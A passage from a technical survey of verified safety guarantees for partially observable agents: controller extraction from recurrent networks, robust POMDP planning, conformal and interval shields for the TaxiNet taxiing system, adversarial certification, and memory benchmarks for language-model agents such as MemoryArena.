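| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Hudák and colleagues evaluate their networks in 512 parallel simulations of about 600 steps, which usually gives them more than 2,000 complete episodes. This is enough to estimate an average return, but not to reliably detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes. A single failure also increases the number of runs needed to establish a strict bound. After one observed failure, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs.

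The bound holds only if the designer chose the network before the test. A network that fails in 0.58% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 512 runs without a failure. If a designer tests 20 such networks, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a perfect record. A designer who chooses a network for its perfect record would have to test it again on new runs to get a valid bound.

In a fast simulator, 30,000 runs may take little time, but they are rarely practical on a physical robot. Halving the allowed failure probability also doubles the number of runs needed, whereas a calculation on a Markov chain can find a probability of one in a billion without observing a failure.

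### The product Markov chain

Controller extraction makes such a calculation possible. It produces a finite-state controller that imitates the network, then combines it with the model into a Markov chain of pairs $(s, n)$, where $s$ is an environment state and $n$ a controller node. Using the convention that each state produces a single observation $z$, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

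$$P(s', n' \mid s, n) = \eta(n' \mid n, z)\sum_a \delta(a \mid n, z)\,T(s, a, s').$$

Here $\delta$ gives the controller's action probabilities and $\eta$ gives the probabilities of its next node. The probability $x(s,n)$ of ever reaching a bad state is 1 if $s$ is bad and 0 if no bad state is reachable from the pair. For all other pairs, it satisfies

$$x(s, n) = \sum_{s', n'} P(s', n' \mid s, n)\, x(s', n').$$

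This gives one linear equation for each pair.

Take a Tiger agent that will open only one door. It listens until two sounds in a row come from the same side, then opens the opposite door. After the first sound it needs just two nodes, one for "last sound from the left" and one for "last sound from the right". With two positions for the tiger, that makes four pairs, and by symmetry there are only two unknowns. Let $x_r$ be the probability of meeting the tiger if the last sound came from the right place, and $x_w$ the probability if it came from the wrong one. Then

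$$x_r = 0.85 \times 0 + 0.15\,x_w, \qquad x_w = 0.85\,x_r + 0.15 \times 1.$$

The solution is $x_r = 0.0258$ and $x_w = 0.1719$. The first sound is correct with probability 0.85, so the total risk is $0.85 \times 0.0258 + 0.15 \times 0.1719 = 0.0477$, or about 4.8%. Similar equations give a mean return of 2.31.

Waiting for a lead of two requires a third listening node and has a risk of 3.0% and a mean return of 3.99. If a designer extracted the two-node controller from a network that had learned to wait for a lead of two, the calculated risk of 4.8% would be correct for the controller but would overstate the network's risk.

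### From hand-designed to learned memory

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined a recurrent network with this kind of check:

1. Compute a policy that meets the requirement when the state is visible, and record the observations and actions it produces.
2. Train an LSTM to predict the actions from the observations.
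3. Read off the network's action probabilities for each observation and memory node, and use them as the controller.
4. Build the Markov chain and check the requirement.
5. If the controller fails, find the states where failure is most likely, improve the action choices that lead there, and retrain the network on new data.

The designer had to supply the rule for moving between nodes. For example, the controller might change node whenever it received an observation it had seen before. The training data also came from a policy that sees the state, so, as with other distilled students, training did little to teach the network to gather information. Carr and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this drawback, which appears in their RockSample problem.

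*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) also extracts the memory rule from the network. Carr, Jansen and Topcu inserted a bottleneck that compresses the memory vector to $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, giving at most $3^B$ nodes. They then ran the modified network in the model and recorded which node followed which.

When the extracted controller fails the check, it may have too few nodes, or the network may need more training. The method distinguishes these cases using the controller's choices in the situations that lead to failure. If the controller chooses almost at random there, the network probably hasn't learned what to do and needs more data. If it consistently chooses a wrong action, more nodes may help.

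In one example, the agent starts in one of three states that look alike and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3. Because its choices aren't random, the method adds a node. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

The learned memory did much better than the hand-designed one on larger problems. On a grid of 625 cells, the mean cost of reaching the goal was 35.3 with the learned memory and 531 with the hand-designed one, while two conventional planners ran out of computer memory. On a navigation task with 160,000 states, the extracted controller had a verified probability of 0.98 of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. The paper reports results within 2% of the optimum, but its figures show larger gaps on two problems that a planner could solve.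 Lower is better on both, and the results were 13.29 against 12.04 on a maze and 5.91 against 5.42 on a grid.

Verifying the Markov chain was quick. In one 312-second run, it took about two seconds, while training the network took 206. The 2021 paper extended the method to models with millions of states and to requirements about the order of events, such as repeatedly visiting one place and then another. Adding nodes generally raised the probability of meeting the requirement, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and verification took longer.

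### Lexpop

Lexpop, a method by Hudák and colleagues, trains the network by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't need a policy that sees the state. PPO trains an LSTM on 256 parallel simulations of the POMDP. The network then runs for about a million more steps, and an extraction method fits a controller to the recorded observations and actions. Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, then builds the Markov chain and computes the controller's value.

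The training reward differs from the objective that Storm checks. In tasks with a target, the agent received a reward of 40 for reaching it and nothing for failing, because penalties usually made agents too cautious. Training also used a discount factor of 0.995, because learning without discounting was unstable. Storm evaluates the controller on the original objective without discounting, so these choices can make the controller worse without making its verified value wrong.

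Hudák and colleagues tried two extraction methods. The first, Alergia, arranges the recorded histories in a tree where histories with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference in how the network behaves after them. Each merged group becomes a node of the extracted controller. If the network's behaviour comes from a finite controller, Alergia finds an equivalent one in the limit of unlimited data. However, the user can't easily control how many nodes it produces.

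The second method trains another neural network, called SIG, to predict the first one's actions using a memory with a fixed number of nodes. A hard choice between nodes would block the small corrections that training depends on, so SIG uses a soft version,

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((p + g)/\tau\big),$$

where $p$ contains a score for each node, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. As training lowers $\tau$, $y$ gets closer to a choice of one node. The user then feeds in every combination of node and observation and writes down the resulting action and next-node probabilities. SIG needs one output per node, so it avoids the $3^B$ growth of the earlier bottleneck.

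The experiments compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading planner that uses the full model to search over beliefs and controllers, with about 30 minutes for each. The Lexpop figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs, and higher is better in every row. The last three rows give the probability of reaching a target.

| Model | States | SAYNT, verified | Network, simulated | Alergia controller, verified | SIG controller, verified |
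|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

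Lexpop's controllers beat SAYNT on the five largest models, where SAYNT mostly used an initial policy without memory and couldn't improve it. On rocks-16, SAYNT clearly beat the controllers, and Lexpop's network was already far behind before extraction, so most of the loss came from training. On maze-10, the network scored higher than SAYNT but the extracted controllers scored slightly lower, so the loss came from extraction.

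The SIG controllers had three nodes, while those from Alergia averaged between 4 and 20. Three nodes can be enough because the controller also uses its latest observation, and evade-n17 has about 158,000 possible observations. A three-node controller for that model gives fewer than a million pairs, which Storm can handle.

A verified controller can still perform poorly. The evade-n17 controllers fail to reach the target about 15% of the time, and the drone controllers 42%. A designer can verify all ten controllers and keep the best without invalidating the result, because the values are calculated rather than estimated from a sample of runs that might have been lucky.

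### When the model itself is uncertain

The two-node Tiger controller has a risk of 4.8% if listening is right 85% of the time, but 8.6% if it is right only 80% of the time. A designer who is unsure of the model can verify the controller against a range of possible models.

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, give each uncertain probability an interval instead of a single value. When they evaluate a controller, they assume the worst values in the intervals at every step. If $C$ is the immediate cost, the worst-case expected cost satisfies

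$$V(s, n) = C(s, n) + \max_{P}\sum_{s', n'} P(s', n' \mid s, n)\,V(s', n'),$$

where the maximum covers every choice of probabilities that the intervals allow. For the Tiger controller, with listening right between 80% and 90% of the time, the worst case is 80% throughout, so the guaranteed limit on its risk is 8.6%. In other problems this calculation can be too pessimistic, because it lets the probabilities depend on the controller's current node, which nature can't see.

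Galesloot and colleagues train a network on the model where the current controller performs worst, extract a new controller from the network, and repeat. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, two probabilities, including how reliably the pilot responds, could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Their method's median worst-case cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for an earlier method. An agent that saw the full state could not have got below 94.2, so hiding the state added at most about 10% to the cost.

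These intervals never include zero, and a transition with zero probability in the model keeps zero probability. The method therefore allows for errors in the model's probabilities but not for transitions missing from the model.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses a finite set of possible models instead. The robust value of a controller is the lowest value it has in any of them,

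$$J = \min_i V_i(s_0, n_0),$$

where $s_0$ and $n_0$ are the starting state and node. If the true environment is in the set, the controller does at least this well there. The paper's algorithm, RFPG, repeatedly finds the worst model and adjusts the controller to do better on it.

Hudák and colleagues built a version of Lexpop for the same problem. After each round of training and extraction, the tool PAYNT finds the model in which the controller does worst. That model joins the training set and gets the largest share of the simulations in the next round. PAYNT searches the whole set of models, so the robust value also covers models the network never trained on. The table gives averages over the middle half of ten one-hour runs, and higher values are better.

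| Problem | Possible models | States | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
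| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

RFPG did better than Lexpop on the two smallest problems and worse on the rest. The biggest gaps somewhat exaggerate the benefit of Lexpop's approach, because RFPG's calculations were so slow on the drone and moving-obstacle problems that Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG to one node. They also adjusted some of Lexpop's training settings for each problem. Choosing the worst model mattered. When they instead added randomly chosen models on the drone problem, training became unstable and the controller's robust value fell far below what the network achieved on its training models.

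On avoid-large, the gap between the network and its SIG controller grew as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of SIG without the fixed set of nodes, so that its memory could take any value. This version performed about as well as the original network on the same models, so the limit on memory had caused the gap. They had allowed up to ten nodes, and the final controllers used 8.8 on average. The network had apparently learned to use its memory to identify both its state and which of the 7,056 models it was in, and ten nodes couldn't hold all of that. More nodes might have narrowed the gap, but would have made the Markov chain to check larger.

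### Which policy has the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the extracted controller and does not directly carry over to the network, as Carr and colleagues stated in 2019. The same is true of Lexpop. An extraction method fits the controller to the histories in its data. If a dangerous situation comes up once in ten million steps, a million steps of data will probably not include it, and the network and the controller may act quite differently there. The Markov chain does include that situation, so the calculation correctly accounts for the controller's behaviour in it, but the network's behaviour there remains unknown.

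A designer who wants the guarantee must therefore use the controller instead of the network. On evade-n17 this loses almost no performance, since the controllers' verified values are within 0.01 of the network's simulated value. On avoid-large it loses some of the network's performance. If the designer uses the network anyway, the verified value is at best weak evidence of the network's safety, which must still be judged from test runs.

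These methods normally guarantee bounded risk. A SIG controller takes its action probabilities from a softmax, which gives every action a nonzero probability, so if an available action could lead to a bad state, the controller will occasionally take it. For zero risk, a designer would have to remove the unsafe actions, for instance with a belief-support shield, and then check the controller again.

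If a controller fails the check, another may still meet the requirement. Finding a good enough controller is undecidable in general, so these methods may fail to find one even when one exists.

The guarantee also requires a correct model with finitely many states and observations. The researchers wrote the benchmark models themselves, so they knew them exactly. A robot that observes the world through a camera and a neural classifier has no exact model, so someone must first estimate from data how often the classifier is wrong in each state.

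## Guarantees estimated from data when a neural network does the seeing

Boeing has built an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway using a camera. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the line, in metres, and the angle at which it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. Engineers understand how the aircraft moves well enough to write down its transition probabilities, but nobody can write down the probability of every image the camera might take, because that depends on the light, the weather and the look of the tarmac.

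Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid this problem by treating the camera and the network together as one noisy sensor. They divided positions and headings into a few classes, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its outputs. For the three heading classes they found:

| True class | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Share correct |
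|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a perception model. Combining this model with the transition probabilities turns the whole system into a Markov chain. A computer can then calculate the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. This gives a bounded-risk guarantee only if the images are independent, representative samples and conditions stay the same.

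This calculation measures the risk of an existing controller. Two later methods use similar data to build a shield.

### A classifier that returns a set of states

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build their shield as follows:

1. For each state $s$ and action $a$, compute the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next few steps if the agent takes $a$ and sees the state from then on. If this is at most $\lambda$, allow $a$ in $s$.
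2. Run the network on labelled images that it did not see in training, and record the probability it gives to the true state in each.
3. Choose a threshold that slightly more than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of these probabilities reach. With 825 images and $\alpha = 5\%$, for example, 785 of them must reach it.
4. In use, return every state whose probability reaches the threshold, instead of only the most probable one.
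5. Allow an action only if step 1 allows it in every state in the returned set.

Steps 2 to 4 are a standard statistical method called conformal prediction. If $C(o)$ is the set returned for image $o$, the method guarantees that

$$\Pr[\,s \in C(o)\,] \ge 1-\alpha$$

for a new image drawn from the same distribution as the labelled ones. This holds however bad the network is, since a bad network simply gets larger sets.

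The guarantee covers one image, and a run contains many. If misses were independent, 95% sets would leave out the true state at least once in 79% of 30-step runs, though most misses would not cause a failure. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for whole runs only for an agent that always sees its state. If it starts safe and the shield always leaves it an action, its probability of failing within $n$ steps is at most

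$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

If the risk of failure is limited to 1% per step, the total risk can still reach 63% over 100 steps. The experiments set the per-step limit $\lambda$ between 10% and 30%, and at 10% the bound on the total risk over 30 steps is 96%. This bound cannot be improved in general, because an agent that fails with probability $\lambda$ at every step reaches it exactly. There is no corresponding theorem for an agent that reads its state from images.

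The shield can also leave the agent with no allowed action, which Scarbro and colleagues call a stuck state. In their model, an aircraft at the left edge of the taxiway pointing left fails unless it turns right. At the same edge but pointing right, it rotates too far if it turns right. If a set contains both states, the shield therefore blocks every action. The agent can get stuck even with perfect perception, because an action can look safe over the next five steps and still lead to a state where every action is too risky. A taxiing aircraft can stop and call for a human, but many systems cannot.

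Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer but enlarged the sets, so the robot got stuck more often. Compared with a shield that used the network's best estimate, the robot sometimes completed more runs at 95% coverage but completed fewer at the higher settings.

### When the agent's actions change what it sees

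The coverage guarantee is an average over the states in the labelled data. Suppose the returned set contains the true state 99% of the time near the centre line, but only 60% of the time near the edges. If 90% of the labelled images come from near the centre line and the rest from near the edges, the average coverage is 95%. With the same network and threshold, a controller that spends half its time near the edges would get only about 80% coverage.

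Designers could collect new images while the shielded agent drives and recalibrate, but the new threshold would change the shield and therefore the agent's behaviour again. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeating this process and leave open whether it would establish their guarantee. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies the same loop among vehicles that react to one another, and looks for a safety margin that is still correct for the behaviour it produces. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance for how much each policy update can change the errors. Other methods adjust the threshold during use, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they may guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, which allows a series of misses at a dangerous moment.

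Another remedy reweights old data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe enough and estimate the expected loss $\ell$ of a new policy $\pi$ from the old one's records:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell(x,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right].$$

They then limit the ratio, using the data to choose a limit that keeps the expected loss within a stated tolerance. In one experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit also improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. But this formula takes the situations $x$ as given. An aircraft's actions affect its later situations, so the ratios would have to be multiplied along the run. A ratio of 1.1 at each step becomes about 14,000 after 100 steps, so a few records could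 dominate the estimate.

### Tracking a range of beliefs

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates a model of TaxiNet's perception one state at a time, because how often the aircraft is in a state does not affect how likely TaxiNet is to misread that state. The paper puts a confidence interval around each estimated probability.

TaxiNet put 91 of the 2,101 images in heading class 1 into class 0, a rate of 4.3%. The 95% interval runs from about 3.5%, the rate at which 91 or more such errors would have a probability of 2.5%, to about 5.3%, the rate at which 91 or fewer would. TaxiNet never put a class 1 image into class 2, so the interval for that error starts at zero. Its upper end, calculated as for failure-free runs but with 2.5% in place of 5%, is 0.18%. With only 100 images and no errors, it would be 3.6%.

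All the intervals must hold at once. With 16 states and 16 outputs there are 256 intervals, so 95% confidence in the whole set allows each one only about a 0.02% chance of failing. That would widen the interval for the error TaxiNet never made to 0.44%.

The shield no longer has one belief, because each perception model within the intervals gives a different one. Instead it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state:

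1. After each action and output, it computes new limits that contain every belief consistent with the old limits and the intervals.
2. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the states in which a shield that sees the state would allow that action, and finds the lowest total that the limits permit.
3. It allows the action if this lowest total is at least a threshold $\beta$.

Scarbro and Mangal turn both calculations into linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Bayes' rule isn't linear, because it multiplies an uncertain belief by an uncertain output probability and then divides by the total. They replace the product with linear inequalities that every possible value of it satisfies, and rescale the variables to remove the division. The resulting limits include every belief that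 can occur and may include some that can't, so the shield may block an action unnecessarily but won't allow one that fails the test.

In their worked example, there are two states, and the state doesn't change. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. An output arrives that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new limits are

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}=0.538, \qquad \frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2}=0.871.$$

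If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when $\beta$ is 0.5 but blocks it when $\beta$ is 0.6.

If the intervals contain the true perception model, and the agent takes only allowed actions, it stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action approved by the state-based shield keeps the agent in the safe states. Even with $\gamma = 1$, as in the experiments, $\beta = 0.95$ gives a guaranteed probability of only 36% of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that to 99% would require $\beta$ to be about 0.9995.

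### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal trained a Deep Q-Network without a shield, giving it the last ten outputs and actions as input. In the tests, the shield replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one. They compared the interval shield with four others. One samples many beliefs within the intervals instead of bounding them all, so it may miss the worst one. Another tracks an ordinary belief using the estimated error rates. A third uses only the latest output, and the fourth is the belief-support shield.

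The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. The rest finished safely. Each figure comes from 200 runs, with perception models drawn at random from the intervals and $\beta$ set for each shield to minimise failures.

| Benchmark | States / outputs | Interval | Sampled beliefs | Single belief | Latest output | Belief support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
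| TaxiNet | 16 / 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle | 50 / 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole | 82 / 82 | Too slow | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel | 344 / 29 | Too slow | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 97.5 | Too large |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often. The two shields with the lowest failure rates never finished a run on either benchmark. TaxiNet has no winning belief support, so the belief-support shield's zero-risk proof doesn't apply there. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, each output nearly identifies the state, and the choice of shield made little difference.

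When Scarbro and Mangal searched for the most harmful perception model within the intervals, the interval shield's failure rate on TaxiNet rose only to 27%, against 37.5% for the single-belief shield. The interval shield's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. In the main TaxiNet test, raising $\beta$ from 0.90 to 0.95 increased its failures from 25.5% to 34%, although a stricter threshold should block more risky actions. Chance or the random replacement actions could explain this increase and much of the gap between the shields. In a separate TaxiNet test of different interval widths, the best failure rates at $\beta = 0.90$ were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, but the interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

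Choosing $\beta$ to maximise safe completions changes the ranking of the shields. The single-belief shield then finished 63% of TaxiNet runs safely and the interval shield 53%. On Refuel, the shield that used only the latest output finished 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%, while the single-belief shield finished 62% safely and failed in 0.5%. Scarbro and Mangal had altered this benchmark so that the rover could no longer observe whether it had crashed or run out of fuel. Tracking the belief let the shield account for these dangers, but often no action was safe enough for it to allow.

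The version with a soundness proof ran on a problem with 50 states but not on one with 82. On TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with about 9 microseconds when using a single belief. Sampling beliefs was still feasible on Refuel, at 384 milliseconds per decision, but that version has no soundness proof.

Scarbro and Mangal also ran the conformal shield, using perception data from the earlier robot simulation. At its safest setting, it failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At the setting where it completed the most runs safely, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. It uses only the current image, so it can't rule out states based on earlier ones.

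### Assumptions and data

| | Conformal shield | Interval shield |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images needed | A sample that matches what the shielded agent will see | Enough in every state, in any proportion |
| Known model needed | Transitions | Transitions, a starting belief and a finite list of outputs |
| Effect of visiting different states | Can break the coverage guarantee | None on the intervals |
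| Effect of a change in how states look | Can break the coverage guarantee | Can move the true probabilities outside the intervals |
| What is guaranteed when acting from images | Coverage for a single image | A minimum probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps |

Neither method protects against a large change in appearance. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports how TaxiNet classified bright and dark images taken with the aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. It classified 964 bright images correctly and mistook 44 for one particular angled heading. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and made the same mistake 621 times. Intervals calculated from the bright images would be far from the dark rates. More bright images would make this worse by narrowing the intervals around rates that are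 wrong for the dark. Designers would need separate data for each lighting condition, or intervals deliberately widened to cover all of them.

Errors can also persist from one image to the next, whereas a POMDP treats each output as an independent draw given the state. Under that assumption, an error rate of 4.3% would produce two wrong outputs in a row about 0.2% of the time. But if glare causes the error, the next image will probably have the same glare, and two errors in a row might be almost as common as one. The interval shield would wrongly treat the second image as independent evidence. Modellers can add glare to the hidden state, but this requires more states and labelled images of each.

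### Images altered by an attacker

Error rates measured on ordinary images are a poor guide to how a network will perform when an attacker changes the pixels to cause a particular mistake. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) calculate how large a change to each pixel a policy can tolerate without reaching an unsafe state.

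Their policy uses one network to estimate the state from the latest image and a second to choose an action from that estimate. Training uses the true state, as in other methods with privileged information. For a given limit on how much the attacker can change the pixels, a verification tool bounds the estimates the first network could produce, then finds every action the second could choose from them. The certifier simulates each action, repeats the calculation at the next image, and builds a tree of all the runs the attacker could cause. If no run in the tree reaches an unsafe state, the certifier tries a larger limit.

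This guarantees zero risk from one known starting state, over a fixed number of steps, under any attack within the limit. It uses no error rates, but it requires a deterministic environment and a simulator that produces the right image for every state. The proof therefore covers small changes to the expected image but doesn't cover a road that looks different from the simulated one.

In three simulated driving tasks, the certifier explored less than 5% of the full tree even over short horizons, because most attacks could not change most actions. Ordinary training earned high rewards but gave no useful certificate. Training against attacks on both the state estimates and the final decisions gave the best balance of reward and certified safety, without a large loss of reward. The certificates covered at most 15 steps. The policies had no memory, so the method would have to be extended for agents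 that keep a history.

### Certificates from sampled runs

If the transitions are also unknown, designers can sample complete runs, for example by counting failure-free runs of a fixed policy. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) also try to identify the situations from which a policy is likely to stay safe. They train an agent on images, compress each image into a short list of numbers, and then fit a linear boundary, called a barrier certificate, between situations that appear safe and the rest.

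Fitting the boundary to the same runs uses up some of the evidence. The theorem they rely on relates the number of runs $N$, the number of violations $k$ and the number of fitted parameters $d$ to a risk bound $\varepsilon$ that may fail with probability at most $\delta$:

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta.$$

With 1,000 runs, no violations, two parameters and $\delta = 0.001$, this gives a bound of 0.92%. Prashant and Easwaran use a simpler formula, which gives 0.47% in the same case. That is too low, so their reported bounds may be somewhat optimistic.

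After the first round of training, the estimated violation probability was between 11% and 41% for Ant, a four-legged robot, and between 21% and 48% for CartPole. The agents then trained further, mainly on situations between a strict and a lenient version of the boundary. In new runs sampled afterwards, the ranges narrowed to 9–18% for Ant and 10–15% for CartPole, and average rewards rose in both tasks. The extra training seems to have improved both performance and safety, but a violation rate of up to 15% or 18% is still high.

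The boundary depends on what the image shows. If a single frame doesn't reveal how fast the pole is falling, a slow fall and a fast one can have the same position relative to the boundary, though the fast one is much more dangerous. Like any bound estimated from test runs, this one assumes that the system will be used under the same conditions as those in the sample.

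## Language-model agents that act on incomplete information

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions the model writes, such as commands or search queries. The program returns each result, and the model reads it before writing its next action. The agent rarely sees everything that matters to its task. It may not have opened every relevant file or web page, and the user may not have said exactly what they want.

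In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe this situation as a POMDP in which each complete response from the model is an action and whatever the program returns is an observation. The history is all the text so far. It sits in the context window, the limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can read at once. When a long task overflows the window, the agent has to continue from something shorter, such as a summary, notes in a file, or old passages that a search program finds.

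Language-model agents have much less information than the small models in the formal work provide. The Tiger problem has two states, and the designer knows how likely each sound is in each of them. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that calls an online service and gets no reply. The service may have failed permanently, or it may be limiting requests for a few minutes. There may also be causes nobody has listed, and nobody knows how often each would lead to a timeout. Without a list of states or any probabilities, the agent can't compute a belief. Researchers can't compute the best achievable return either, so they mostly compare agents with one another.

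### MemoryArena

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, built a benchmark called MemoryArena. It has 701 tasks, each made up of several subtasks. The agent does each subtask in a separate session and can carry information forward only through its memory. Later subtasks depend on earlier ones:

- In shopping, the agent buys six products that must be compatible with one another.
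- In travel planning, one traveller has a fixed itinerary and five to eight others join, with requests such as a hotel rated higher than another traveller's.
- In web search, each new query adds a condition that the answer must meet.
- In mathematics and physics, the agent works through a derivation from a research paper.

He and colleagues tested 13 set-ups of three kinds. Four models received the full text of earlier sessions. Five memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, extracted and stored facts or lessons. Four retrieval systems searched a store of past text for relevant passages. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for some of these set-ups and for a later test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the results are from 2026.

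| Model and memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full text | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini, Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini, retrieval by similarity | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full text | 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 60 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full text | 13 | 0 | 6 | 37 | 40 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, retrieval by similarity | 4 | 0 | 27 | 37 | 63 | 26 |

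Retrieval helped most in web search, where tasks average over 120,000 tokens of text, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance on shopping tasks. Stronger models released later in 2026 may do better.

No agent completed a travel task, which requires every individual plan to be right, but the agents differed widely in how many of the travellers' constraints they satisfied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full text satisfied 89% of the constraints and got 20% of the individual plans entirely right. If each plan had an independent 20% chance of being right, an agent would complete the task for a group of seven about once in 78,000 attempts. The same model satisfied only 42% of the constraints with retrieval and 15% with Letta. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), agents built on the much smaller Qwen3-8B satisfied between 2.6% and 4.0%, whatever type of memory they used.

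Success rates fell as tasks went on. He et al. attribute this to "belief drift", in which small errors in the agent's estimate of the state accumulate from session to session until they dominate its decisions. One of their tests suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They grouped travel constraints by the length of the chain of earlier decisions each depended on. For agents with the full text, the pass rate fell from 48% for the shortest chains to 15% for the longest. These rates count only cases in which the agent had met the earlier constraints, so earlier errors can't explain the fall. The agents seem to have had trouble using information they already had.

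A second test supports the same conclusion. When He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks, with short summaries of how to reach them, the success rate rose by 16 percentage points from 26% in mathematics, but by only 5 points in search and travel and less than 2 in shopping.

Small differences between memory systems on this benchmark are weak evidence that one is better. In August 2026, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues compared their company's product with three alternatives in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, using GPT-5-mini throughout. Their product averaged 20.5% and the best alternative 13.6%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Retrieval by similarity averaged 13.5% in their test, compared with 20% in the benchmark's original test. That gap is nearly as large as their product's lead, although some of it may be because they used only part of the search and travel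 tasks.

### Storing conclusions with probabilities

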